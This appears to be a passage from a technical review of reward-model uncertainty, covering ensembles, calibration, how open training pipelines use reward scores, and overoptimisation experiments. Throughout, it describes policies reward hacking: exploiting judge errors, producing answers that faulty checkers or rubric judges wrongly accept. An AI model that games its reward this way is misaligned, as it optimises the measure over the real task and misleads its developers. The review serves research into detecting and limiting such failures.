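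*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) splits the expected disagreement in an ensemble into two terms. The first comes from the constant offset each member adds to all answers to a given prompt, and the second from errors that vary between those answers. Only the second can change which answer scores highest. Putting all members on a common scale across the dataset doesn't remove the first term, because a member can have the right average and still score one prompt's answers too high and another's too low.

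Offsets also make the penalty less able to distinguish between answers. Suppose that, without offsets, the scores of a familiar answer have a standard deviation of 0.2 and those of an unfamiliar answer 1.0. Subtracting one standard deviation then lowers the unfamiliar answer's score by 0.8 more than the familiar one's. If unrelated offsets add a variance of 4.5 to both, as in the example with scores of 2 and 5, the standard deviations become 2.13 and 2.35, and the difference in penalty shrinks to about 0.2.

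One remedy is to centre the scores. *RewardUQ* adds a small penalty on (r⁺ + r⁻)² to the training loss of its ensembles, which pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero. Both models in the example would then give 0.5 and −0.5, so they would no longer disagree. The paper calls this step crucial and often overlooked, but for ensembles of heads, its search for the best settings turned the penalty off for three of the ten base models. The penalty applies only to training pairs, so offsets can return on new prompts. When several answers to a prompt are available, a developer can also subtract each ensemble member's average score over those answers from its individual scores.

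The other remedy is to compute the uncertainty of the difference between two answers' scores. In an ensemble, this is the standard deviation, across members, of A's score minus B's, which is zero in the example. With a linear head, features that both answers share, such as the topic of the prompt, cancel in z⁺ − z⁻, so the comparisons add no information about how those features affect the score. The formula for a single answer includes the resulting uncertainty, which is irrelevant to comparing A with B, while (z_A − z_B)′H⁻¹(z_A − z_B) leaves it out.

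The heads of real ensembles differ by more than constant offsets in their scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* subtracted the rejected answer's score from the accepted answer's score for each of its ten heads, which cancels any offset common to both scores. The variance of these differences across heads was also substantial.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) avoids the problem by modelling the preference probability itself. Its reward model gives each answer a utility and a confidence score. The difference in utilities sets the mean of a Beta distribution over the probability, and the two confidence scores set its concentration τ. With a mean of 73%, raising τ from 4 to 100 reduces the standard deviation from about 20 percentage points to about 4.

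It is less clear what that confidence measures. The model reads some example preferences before it judges a pair, and training penalises confident distributions less when there are more examples. Hong and colleagues prove that, if the network could fit each training pair freely, the best τ would depend only on the number of examples and on constants that the developer chooses, so it would be the same for easy and hard pairs. A real network can't do this, so its confidence may still vary usefully, but the training objective doesn't guarantee it.

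### What calibration measures can miss

Calibration tests usually report the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an evaluator sorts the predictions into bins, such as 70% to 80%, and finds the gap between the average prediction and the actual success rate in each bin. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) notes that a model that always predicts the overall success rate has an ECE of zero. The paper gives more weight to the Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, which also improves when a model better distinguishes successes from failures.

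A good Brier score may not help to choose among answers to one prompt. Zhang and colleagues warn that confidence scores with good overall calibration often fail to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Suppose a policy gets 90% of its answers right on easy questions and 10% on hard ones. A judge that assigns 0.9 to every answer to an easy question and 0.1 to every answer to a hard one is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for best-of-n and GRPO, which compare answers to the same question.

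Calibration tests for Bradley-Terry models should use score differences. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) grouped pairs by score difference and found that the predicted probabilities matched human choices well on data like the training set. Agnihotri and Kapoor instead applied the logistic function to single scores from an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The predicted probabilities averaged 0.90, but 47% of the answers were correct. This mismatch is expected because a single Bradley-Terry score has no fixed zero.

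### Whether disagreement predicts error

A model's probabilities can be well calibrated even when its estimate of epistemic uncertainty is poor, as Gleave and Irving found with models that judged summaries. Their ensemble's average prediction was well calibrated against human preferences. They then tested whether disagreement between the ensemble's members helped to choose which comparisons to label (active learning).

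Gleave and Irving trained an ensemble of 417-million-parameter reward models on up to 4,096 labels selected from a pool of 92,858 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. At each step, they drew 16 comparisons at random and selected one. They tried selecting the comparison on which the ensemble members disagreed most, the one with a predicted preference closest to 50%, and the one containing the summary that a randomly chosen member scored highest. Over five training runs, none of these rules gave significantly better accuracy on held-out human labels than selecting at random.

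The choice of rule might have been the problem, so Gleave and Irving tested the uncertainty estimates directly. They trained a reward model on all the human data, treated its preference probabilities as the truth, and used it to label data for new ensembles, so they knew the exact amount of label noise. They measured each ensemble's error as the KL divergence between its predicted preference and the true one, then ranked the cases by error and by disagreement and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42 members.

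Even a perfect uncertainty estimate would not give a correlation of 1, because it predicts only the typical size of an error, and actual errors vary around that. But 0.36 is low, and prompt offsets can't explain it, because the experiment measured disagreement between preference probabilities, where offsets cancel. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Training on different halves of the data didn't help significantly. These results come from one task and models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the second experiment used another reward model as its reference.

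*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, covers a wider range of models and estimators. It compares ensembles of heads, ensembles of adapters, dropout and the Bayesian linear head. The base models are general Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and versions with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that another team had already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapter and dropout methods ran only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they require. Each method was trained on one of three preference datasets: UltraFeedback with about 62,000 pairs, Skywork with 77,000 and Tulu 3 with 273,000. The final test used RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs with known preferences.

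The study calls a prediction confident when the score intervals of the two answers don't overlap. Its ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes:

ranking score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

T and F are the shares of predictions that are correct and incorrect, and CT and CF are the shares that are confidently correct and confidently incorrect. A model that is right on 80% of pairs and confident about all of them gets 0.40. If its confident predictions are correct on only 50% of all pairs and incorrect on 5%, it gets 0.46, so a model can score higher by being confident less often. The study also reports the ECE and a bound error, which measures how far actual preference rates fall outside the predicted bounds. The bound error is of little use alone, because an interval from 0% to 100% always has zero error.

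The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it did worse than the ensemble of heads when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The base model mattered more. Both methods keep the base network fixed, and they improved greatly when that network had already been trained to score preferences. With general base models, they fell behind adapters and dropout, which can also change the embedding.

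Larger models generally ranked higher, but with diminishing gains, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Most methods had an ECE below 0.10 and a bound error below 0.04, but bound error rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter model. Part of the benefit of a better base model is higher accuracy, which the ranking score also rewards. The more specific gain was that confident correct predictions increased while confident errors stayed low.

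The team chose not to test whether better uncertainty estimates improve reinforcement learning, because many other factors influence a training run. It considers testing the estimates in isolation a more reliable foundation than resource-intensive end-to-end comparisons. This is a reasonable way to compare estimators, but a high ranking score on RewardBench is not evidence that the same estimator would improve a policy.

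*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), which also uses conformal intervals in GRPO, found similarly inconsistent results. On three preference datasets, it measured prediction error on the half of the samples with the lowest estimated uncertainty. Choosing that half with dropout, ensembles or conformal quantile intervals generally gave lower error than choosing it at random, but how the three methods compared with each other depended on the dataset and the measure. The paper's own method had the lowest error throughout.

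### Estimates on answers that training has changed

Neither Gleave and Irving nor *RewardUQ* tested uncertainty estimates on the answers a policy learns to write while optimising against the reward model. Bai and colleagues restrict their calibration result to answers like those in the training data, and give this limit as a reason to collect new labels and update the reward model as the policy changes.

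Agnihotri and Kapoor measured a judge's calibration during reinforcement learning. They work at the company that built the judge, a 27-billion-parameter language model with an added head that returns the probability that a mathematical answer is correct. They adjusted its probabilities with two parameters, using 1,024 labelled answers from four older models, and then kept the judge fixed. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against it for 100 steps of GRPO and checked all 25,600 of the policy's training answers against an answer key that the judge never saw.

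The judge's expected calibration error (ECE) on these answers was 0.074. A second judge, which used the same base model but took the probability from its next-word predictions, had an ECE of 0.141 in its own run. The first judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, and there was no sign that the policy had learned to exploit the judge. The policy trained with the first judge scored 1.3 percentage points higher on a held-out mathematics test than the policy trained with the second, a difference within the noise.

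Calibration got worse on harder problems. In another run, on 1,758 problems that the original policy mostly failed, the judge's average probability was 0.28, while only 17% of the answers were correct. The judge still ranked answers fairly well. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, it gave the correct one the higher probability 89% of the time, compared with 96% in the first run. On fixed sets of answers from the four older models, those that the judge scored above 0.9 before adjustment were correct 87% to 94% of the time in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following, but only about 75% of the time in code and graduate-level science.

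This is encouraging evidence that calibration can hold up under some optimisation. But 100 steps with a small policy and a much larger judge is a mild test, and the overoptimisation experiments of 2022 involved much stronger optimisation against much weaker reward models. The judge also estimates the probability of a checkable fact, so its success doesn't show that the spread of an ensemble's preference scores would remain informative under the same optimisation.

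### Variance that comes from people

Even an accurate variance can lead to a bad decision if it measures disagreement between people and the developer treats it as a lack of knowledge. Annotators' choices may depend on what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is information the reward model never receives as input, such as the annotators' income or the instructions they followed.

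Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, but a minority needs the information badly. The researchers prove that standard Bradley-Terry training, given unlimited data of this kind, ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that annotators prefer an answer to a randomly chosen alternative. The Borda count ignores how strongly each person feels, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. They also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank answers by average benefit. More labels therefore don't guarantee that an answer's score will approach its average benefit, as the argument for using posterior means requires.

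A variance penalty can make this worse. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers the benefit by 0.1 points for four students in five and raises it by 5 points for the fifth. The average benefit is 0.92 and the standard deviation is 2.04, so subtracting one standard deviation gives −1.12, and a system that applies this penalty would omit the grant. More labels would shrink a penalty caused by limited data, but they would not remove this one, because the students have different needs. Applied across all prompts, it would steer the policy towards answers that nobody minds and away from answers that help some people a great deal.

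In other cases a penalty for disagreement is useful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on pairs of answers, half labelled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, with nothing in the data to mark which was which. They tested the models on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of the pairs. The distributional model with a list of possible values did so in 32% when it used the mean of each distribution, but in only 13% when it used the 1st percentile. On ordinary prompts, the 1st-percentile score agreed with human judgements of helpfulness 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the standard model.

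Here the disagreement came from a conflict between helpfulness and safety. The developer had a reason to prioritize safety, but that reason did not come from the variance. The experiment also tested only how reward models rank existing answers and did not train a chatbot with the cautious score.

### Modelling the two kinds separately

In principle, a developer can estimate both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty and penalise only one. The appendix to *RewardUQ* gives the standard decomposition. The total variance of a preference label is the variance of the predicted probability across plausible models, which is epistemic, plus the average label variance within each model, which is aleatoric. If two models both predict 50%, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. If one predicts 10% and the other 90%, they are 0.16 and 0.09. The total is 0.25 in both cases, but more labels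 would probably help only in the second.

The evidence is better for the aleatoric part. In an artificial test where hidden context affected only some of the options, the distributional models of Siththaranjan and colleagues gave those options a high variance. On the chatbot data, the researchers measured what share of the variation in value the answers themselves explained. For the mean-and-variance model, this share was 0.89 with only helpfulness labels, 0.77 with only harmlessness labels, and 0.53 with both. The other version showed the same pattern, with shares of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. A drop can therefore reveal that a dataset mixes different standards, but the shares aren't comparable between versions, since 0.53 came from mixed labels in one and from harmlessness labels alone in the other.

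Epistemic uncertainty is harder to estimate well than aleatoric uncertainty. Gleave and Irving estimated epistemic uncertainty from the spread between ensemble members and aleatoric uncertainty from their average prediction, but the spread predicted error only weakly. A variance estimate that the network itself outputs can also miss the reward model's confident mistakes on unfamiliar answers.

Some methods use estimates of both ignorance and disagreement during training. *Calibrating the Evaluator* (2026) describes Singha's method, which models the two jointly and uses the result to give unreliable rewards less weight. It cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%. Penalising either kind of uncertainty could make a policy more cautious, so this reduction doesn't show that the method distinguished between them.

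Collecting several labels for the same pair would test the source of the uncertainty more directly. If ten annotators split five to five and the models all predict about 50%, the uncertainty mostly reflects annotator disagreement. If all ten choose the same answer but the models' predictions differ, it mostly reflects what the models haven't learned. However, most preference datasets don't keep the individual votes.

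## What published training pipelines do with reward scores

Developers act on doubts about their reward scores mostly when preparing preference labels, or by applying the same limits to every answer. Five recent pipelines are documented in detail: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V4, Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Nano and Apertus 1.5. In each, the policy update uses a single number for each answer, with no variance or interval.

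A pipeline uses uncertainty explicitly when it treats a label or answer differently for being more doubtful, for instance by dropping a pair of answers that the judge scored almost equally. A KL penalty or a cap on training steps is an indirect safeguard, because it limits optimisation against every score, reliable or not.

Technical reports are imperfect evidence of how a model was trained. If a report doesn't mention an ensemble, the developer may still have used one, or tried one and dropped it. The Olmo and Apertus teams also publish code and data, so outsiders can check what their reports leave out. The strongest models are closed, and their developers disclose little about how they produce or use reward scores, so this section mainly covers models with public weights.

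### What early recipes kept

In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to rank between four and nine answers to a prompt. They split each ranking into pairs and trained one reward model on them, giving each pair the same weight whether it compared first place with second or first with last.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with a language model's judgements. It used the judge's probability as the label, so a pair could be labelled 0.7 instead of 1. When the judge reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and the researchers clamped them to between 0.4 and 0.6. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 0.99 corresponds to a score difference of 4.6, while a label of 0.6 corresponds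 to only 0.41. Clamping therefore limited how far one overconfident judgement could pull two scores apart, but it reduced 0.99 to 0.6 whether or not the judge's confidence was justified.

For *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) asked annotators how much better the preferred answer was, on a four-step scale, and put the reply into the training loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

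Here σ is the logistic function and m is a margin that is larger for clearer preferences. With m = 1, a score difference of 2 gives the same loss as a difference of 1 without a margin, so training pushes clearly ranked answers further apart. After training, the grade is reflected only in a wider gap between two point scores. Llama 2 had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and used a rule to choose between their scores.

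*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) removed the margin because its benefit shrank as the amount of data grew. It still used the annotators' grades to filter out pairs whose answers were rated as similar.

### How current pipelines label preferences

Filtering of this kind continues, though the labels now often come from a language model. To train the helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of answers four times, with the order of the answers shuffled. DeepSeek averaged the four judgements and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1, which left 66,000 pairs. Averaging four judgements halves the random error if they are independent, and shuffling counteracts a preference for whichever answer comes first, but neither step removes mistakes that DeepSeek-V3 makes every time.

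The filter uses only the average difference. A pair with four differences of 1.5 and a pair with differences of 3, 3, 0 and 0 both average 1.5, so both pass and count equally from then on, even though the judge was consistent only about the first. The filter may also harm calibration, because training without close pairs gives a reward model little signal that some answers are about equally good.

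Apertus, a Swiss project that builds open models, used a 235-billion-parameter judge in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) to rate answers from a pool of 24 models on a scale of 1 to 5 for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The team averaged the five possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. The result is finer than a whole-number rating, but it doesn't record the judge's uncertainty, because an answer rated 4 with certainty and one split evenly between 3 and 5 both score 4.0.

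The average isn't enough for the next step, which selects two answers to each prompt. The highest-scoring answer becomes "chosen" and the lowest-scoring one "rejected", and direct preference optimisation trains on that pair. In a later, online stage, the 8-billion-parameter model writes 12 answers per prompt and a smaller judge scores them. If all 12 were equally good and the judge's errors were independent, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the highest and lowest scores would still differ by about one point on average, and training would treat those two answers like any other pair.

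The rule is still reasonable, because when the answers do differ in quality, the judge is less likely to misorder the highest- and lowest-scoring answers than any other pair. The team chose it because earlier research had found it the strongest of several ways to form pairs. A developer could keep the rule and still give less weight to pairs with close scores.

For the reasoning model in *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI labeled preference pairs by which model wrote each answer, without scoring individual pairs. For each of 200,000 prompts, the chosen answer came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. These labels are right on average, but a pair is mislabeled whenever the small model gives the better answer. On IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, the large model scored 87.4% and the small one 62.3%.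 If their successes were independent, the small model would succeed where the large one failed about 8% of the time.

The pairs still raised a 7-billion-parameter development model's average on ten benchmarks with checkable answers from 70.3 to 72.9. Further training on only the chosen answers lowered the average to 64.5. The Olmo team infers that the difference in quality between the two answers matters more than the quality of either, which would explain why a method can work without estimating the uncertainty of any pair.

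NVIDIA preserves more of the original ratings. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the reward model is itself a language model, which reasons about two answers before scoring them. It gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). NVIDIA trained it by reinforcement learning with this reward:

R = −10 · (format error) − |error in score 1| − |error in score 2| − |error in ranking|

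The reward model thus learns to predict the strength of a preference, but not how much annotators disagree. A penalty on absolute error is smallest, on average, when the model predicts the median of the plausible ratings. If six annotators in ten would rate an answer 4 and the other four would rate it 1, the best prediction is 4, the same as for an answer that all ten would rate 4.

### From the score to the policy

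During reinforcement learning, Nemotron 3 Nano generates 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 calls to the reward model, so NVIDIA arranges the answers in a circle and compares each one only with its two neighbours. Each answer receives two scores, one as the first answer in a pair and one as the second, and their average is its basic reward. An answer with scores of 3 and 5 therefore gets the same basic reward as one with two 4s, although the difference between the scores would have given a rough estimate of uncertainty without extra calls to the reward model.

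NVIDIA's tiebreaker even makes some close calls look clearer. If two answers get the same helpfulness score, it adds 3.5 minus the ranking score to the first answer's score and subtracts the same amount from the second's. With whole-number rankings, the adjusted scores always differ. For example, if both answers score 4 and the ranking is 3, a slight preference for the first, their scores for that comparison become 4.5 and 3.5, the same gap as between a 4 and a 3.

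Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes averaging the weights of several reward models into a single model. This model produces only one score, so disagreement among the original models is not available during policy training.

Other teams use a public reward model. For the first version of *Apertus* (2025), the team scored answers with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 26 million preference pairs. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses a related model of the same size. Both teams chose prompts to allow for their reward model's weaknesses. The Apertus team applied the reward model to prompts it considered uncontroversial, where people should mostly agree about what makes an answer good. The Rufus-Air team found that the reward model struggled during training to judge answers consistently for the complex instructions in one dataset, HelpSteer3, and the team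 trained the released model on prompts from a different dataset. These choices use uncertainty explicitly, but for whole groups of prompts at a time.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops scalar reward models. On tasks that no program can check, the policy also acts as the judge, scoring answers against a rubric (a list of criteria for the task), and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. DeepSeek describes the scoring as highly robust and says that it needs few human annotations, but reports no error rate for the scores. Because the judge and the policy share the same weights, they may well make the same mistakes, and repeating the judgement would not expose them.

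Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) uses a similar arrangement, in which the model compares its own answers. The team also keeps updating the judge on tasks with checkable answers, so that it adapts to the answers the policy currently writes, though it does so directly only on tasks of that kind.

DeepSeek-V4's final training stage uses no reward scores. DeepSeek distils more than ten specialist models into one student by minimising a weighted sum of KL divergences:

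loss = Σ w_i · KL(π_student ‖ π_i)

Here π_i is specialist i and w_i is its weight, which typically reflects the specialist's importance. DeepSeek could also lower the weight of a specialist trained on an unreliable reward. But each specialist has only one weight, so lowering it would reduce the influence of the specialist's well-supported answers along with its doubtful ones.

The final training stage for the smaller Apertus 1.5 model doesn't use a numerical score either. A judge reads the model's answer and writes advice on how it could better follow the project's charter, a statement of the values the model should uphold. Training then moves the model's word probabilities towards those it would have had with the advice in its prompt. The judge could express doubt in the advice, but this would affect training only to the extent that the model responds to it.

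| Pipeline | Preference labels | Reward score | Policy update or final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Rankings split into equal pairs | One reward model | Point score with a KL penalty |
| Constitutional AI | Judge's probabilities, some clamped to 40–60% | One reward model | Point score |
| Llama 2 | Strength of preference, as a margin | Two reward models, with a rule to choose between them | Point score with a KL penalty |
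| *DeepSeek-R1* | Four judgements averaged, small differences dropped | Helpfulness or safety model, depending on the prompt; rules for reasoning | Point score, with learned rewards only in the last 400 steps |
| *Gemma 3 Technical Report* | Human feedback | Weight-averaged reward models; code execution and known answers | Reinforcement learning, plus distillation from a larger teacher |
| *Olmo 3*, reasoning model | Stronger model's answer always preferred | Checkers; one judge for chat | Point score, no KL penalty |
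| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Graded helpfulness and ranking | Average of two comparisons; checkers in separate stages | Point score adjusted for length |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Few human annotations, with rubrics | The policy as judge; checkers | Specialists distilled without reward scores |
| *Rufus-Air* | No new labels | One public reward model | Point score with a length penalty |
| *Apertus 1.5* | Highest- and lowest-scoring answers paired | Average of the judge's rating distribution; checkers in a separate stage | Checkers in reinforcement learning, unweighted pairs afterwards |

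Developers report more statistics about their finished models than about their rewards. DeepSeek marks results for R1 that pass a significance test at the 1% level. The Olmo team ran 14 models three times each and found an average standard deviation of 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.25 points on the MATH benchmark. Neither statistic accounts for a judge that makes the same error every time.

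The benchmark used to evaluate a model can also resemble its training signal. DeepSeek-V3 produced the preference labels for R1 using the prompt format of ArenaHard, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model judges the answers. Over the last stage of training, which included the learned rewards, R1's ArenaHard score rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 78.1% to 79.8%. Developers would expect a stage aimed at general helpfulness to affect the ArenaHard score more, but some of the gain may come from learning what this style of judging favours.

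### Limits that apply to every answer

DeepSeek's most direct protection against a faulty reward model is to use it only briefly. The second stage of reinforcement learning for R1 lasts 1,700 steps, and rewards from preference models are used only in the last 400. DeepSeek found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. It set the limit from experience with the whole run, and the limit applies equally to prompts on which the reward model is reliable.

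The KL penalty can have contributed only a little to this. Its coefficient was 0.001 in the first stage of reinforcement learning. At the exact solution given earlier, a reward advantage of 0.01 would multiply an answer's odds by about 22,000. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty didn't tie the policy to its starting point.

The Olmo team dropped the penalty and reports that this did not cause overoptimisation or unstable training. Most of the team's rewards come from checkers, which may be why it could do without the penalty. But on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark where a language model judges the answers, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 78.6 before reinforcement learning, 74.2 after 750 steps and 69.1 after 2,300. Scores on that benchmark vary by only about 1.2 points between runs. Between steps 750 and 2,300, the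 model's score on a test of following unfamiliar instructions rose by 20 points. The longer run improved what the checkers measure but made ordinary conversation worse, at least by this judge's standard.

Mixing tasks partly solved the problem. When the Olmo team trained a smaller model only on checkable instructions, its AlpacaEval score fell as its instruction-following score rose. A mixture that included chat prompts, with a language model judging the responses, reached similar instruction-following scores and kept the AlpacaEval score high. The mixture produced lower rewards during training than single-domain training did, but its benchmark results were no worse. The team suggests that the mixture may leave the policy less room to exploit any one reward.

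Early stopping appears in preference training too. The Olmo team treats the size of the preference dataset as a setting to tune, because training on more pairs eventually makes the model worse. The Rufus-Air team monitors reinforcement learning by scoring answers to prompts from a separate benchmark every five steps. This can reveal gains that don't carry over to new prompts. But the score comes from a reward model, so answers it scores too highly would look like progress.

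Several developers also correct for length, since reward models are known to prefer long answers. DeepSeek balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers in R1's preference data, and the Rufus-Air team subtracts a penalty that grows linearly with length. NVIDIA instead corrected for length because Nemotron's hidden reasoning kept growing, even though the reward model scores only the final answer. A bonus for answers shorter than the others in their group cut the model's verbosity by 30% without a loss of accuracy. Corrections like these address one error whose direction developers already know, and don't help with errors that nobody has noticed.

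Averaging judgements reduces random error, but scores from one judge are rarely independent. The Apertus team found that its judge's ratings for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following were highly correlated, so in the online stage it asked the judge to rate only helpfulness. This took less compute and lost little information.

### From learned rewards to answer checkers

The largest change since 2024 is the shift towards rewarding checkable answers. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in *Tulu 3* for training in which a program compares an answer with a known solution or tests whether it follows an instruction. The Allen Institute made this the last stage of post-training for OLMo 2 (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). The Qwen Team trained Qwen3 with rewards from rules, a language model that compares answers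 with a reference, and an ordinary reward model trained on preferences (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025).

Apertus 1.5 uses only checkers in its reinforcement learning stage and leaves matters of judgement to the preference stage that follows. NVIDIA trains on checkable tasks both before and after the stage that uses its learned reward model. For Olmo 3's reasoning model, a language-model judge scores responses to about a fifth of the 104,869 reinforcement learning prompts, and programs score the rest.

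An experiment by the Apertus team suggests that a judge can sometimes replace checkers as the source of reward. Starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model, the team ran either reinforcement learning with checkers or online preference training with a judge that ran no formal checks. The score on IFEval, which does use formal checks, rose from 80.2 to 85.8 with the checkers and to 86.1 with the judge. It was 80.0 after preference training on a fixed set of answers and 89.6 after training with the checkers and then the judge. On a second test, which used multi-turn conversations, the model trained with checkers scored 83.0 and the one trained with the judge scored 81.4. The two methods differ in more than their source of reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward errors. It does show that training on fallible scores of the policy's current answers can improve a skill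 that a program can measure.

Checkers also make mistakes. In mathematics, the Olmo team's program tidies up the answer and compares it with a reference answer. It gives no reward to a correct answer if it fails to recognise the answer's form or if the reference is wrong. In programming, a faulty solution gets full reward if the tests miss the fault. NVIDIA uses at most 50 tests per problem to save time, which makes missed faults more likely.

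Language models also write many of the tests. For part of its programming data, the Olmo team had a model generate both a solution and a set of tests for each problem. The team kept a problem if the solution passed more than 80% of the tests, then deleted the tests it failed. This removes many faulty tests, but if the solution was faulty, it also removes the tests that caught the fault.

A perfectly accurate checker can still measure only part of a task. When Nemotron 3 Nano has to summarise a document in a prescribed data format, NVIDIA rewards it for matching the format exactly and, for simplicity, ignores the content. This leaves almost no uncertainty about whether the format is right, but the reward doesn't measure whether the summary is correct.

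The damage from a given error rate depends on how hard the task is. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones. If the policy is right 20% of the time, about 17% of the rewarded answers are wrong, but if it is right only 2% of the time, that share rises to 72%. A developer who reports a single error rate for a checker, measured on easier problems, would greatly understate the problem on the hardest tasks the policy can solve.

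If such errors were random, training would still favour correct answers, because their expected reward would be 0.95, compared with 0.05 for incorrect ones. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards. Systematic errors, which *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) examines, are more worrying because a policy can learn to produce whatever the checker wrongly accepts.

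Rubrics extend checking to tasks without a single right answer, but they bring back some of the judgement that checkers were meant to avoid. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies cases where a language model wrongly marked a criterion as met. In one type, the judge gave full credit when an answer met only one part of a two-part criterion. In another, it accepted fewer items than the criterion required. Both errors are systematic, so a policy could learn to do only part of what a criterion requires. In the same study, three judges compared 500 pairs of answers with and without a rubric. A majority reached a clear verdict both with and without the rubric on 432 pairs, but all three judges agreed on only 255, and the majority verdict alone doesn't show this disagreement.

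## Tests of one uncertain reward model in several stages

None of the pipelines described above passes an estimate of reward error to the policy update, so evidence on whether doing so would help has to come from experiments. Most experiments change only one stage, but a few use the same uncertain reward model in two or three, usually to select among sampled answers and, in a separate run, to train a policy by reinforcement learning. These few come closest to testing a whole pipeline. Several also let readers examine how much of an ensemble's benefit comes from averaging the scores and how much from penalising disagreement between them.

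### Five reward models with different seeds

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) kept the design of the 2022 overoptimisation experiments but replaced the single reward model with five. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences supplied the gold reward and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels because human annotators often disagree about that much. The five reward models started from the same pretrained network and saw the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which changed the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. The main experiments used reward models with 44 million parameters and a policy with 1.4 billion.

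The researchers combined the five scores into one using three of the rules derived earlier: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. They tested each rule in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples (about 8.4 nats) and in 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

In best-of-n with clean labels, the ensembles' final gold reward was about 30% higher than the average single reward model's. With noisy labels it was about 75% higher, though the abstract gives the maximum as 70%. Selecting by the average score still led to overoptimisation with noisy labels, while the two cautious rules avoided it.

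In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules alone reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a small coefficient of 0.01 stopped it, with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which constrained the policy enough to lower its gold reward.

Of the five reward models, the one with the highest loss on held-out preferences did not overoptimise in best-of-n, while some with lower losses did. A developer who used this validation loss to choose a single model could therefore have picked a worse one.

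Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement during reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, the variance between the five scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their average, but only by about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. The penalty had trained the policy to avoid answers that the reward models scored differently, so low disagreement at the end of training is not separate evidence that the answers are good.

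For the main comparison, the researchers chose each method's KL coefficient based on its final gold reward, which would be more expensive for a developer to measure with real annotators. The variance multiplier seems to matter less, since most reasonable values worked.

### Reward models with different pretraining

Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensemble predicted error poorly because every member started from the same pretrained model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of shared pretraining. They pretrained five language models from scratch, differing only in random seed, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries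 consistent with the source. The first two used human preference labels, and the third used a model trained to detect whether one text supports another.

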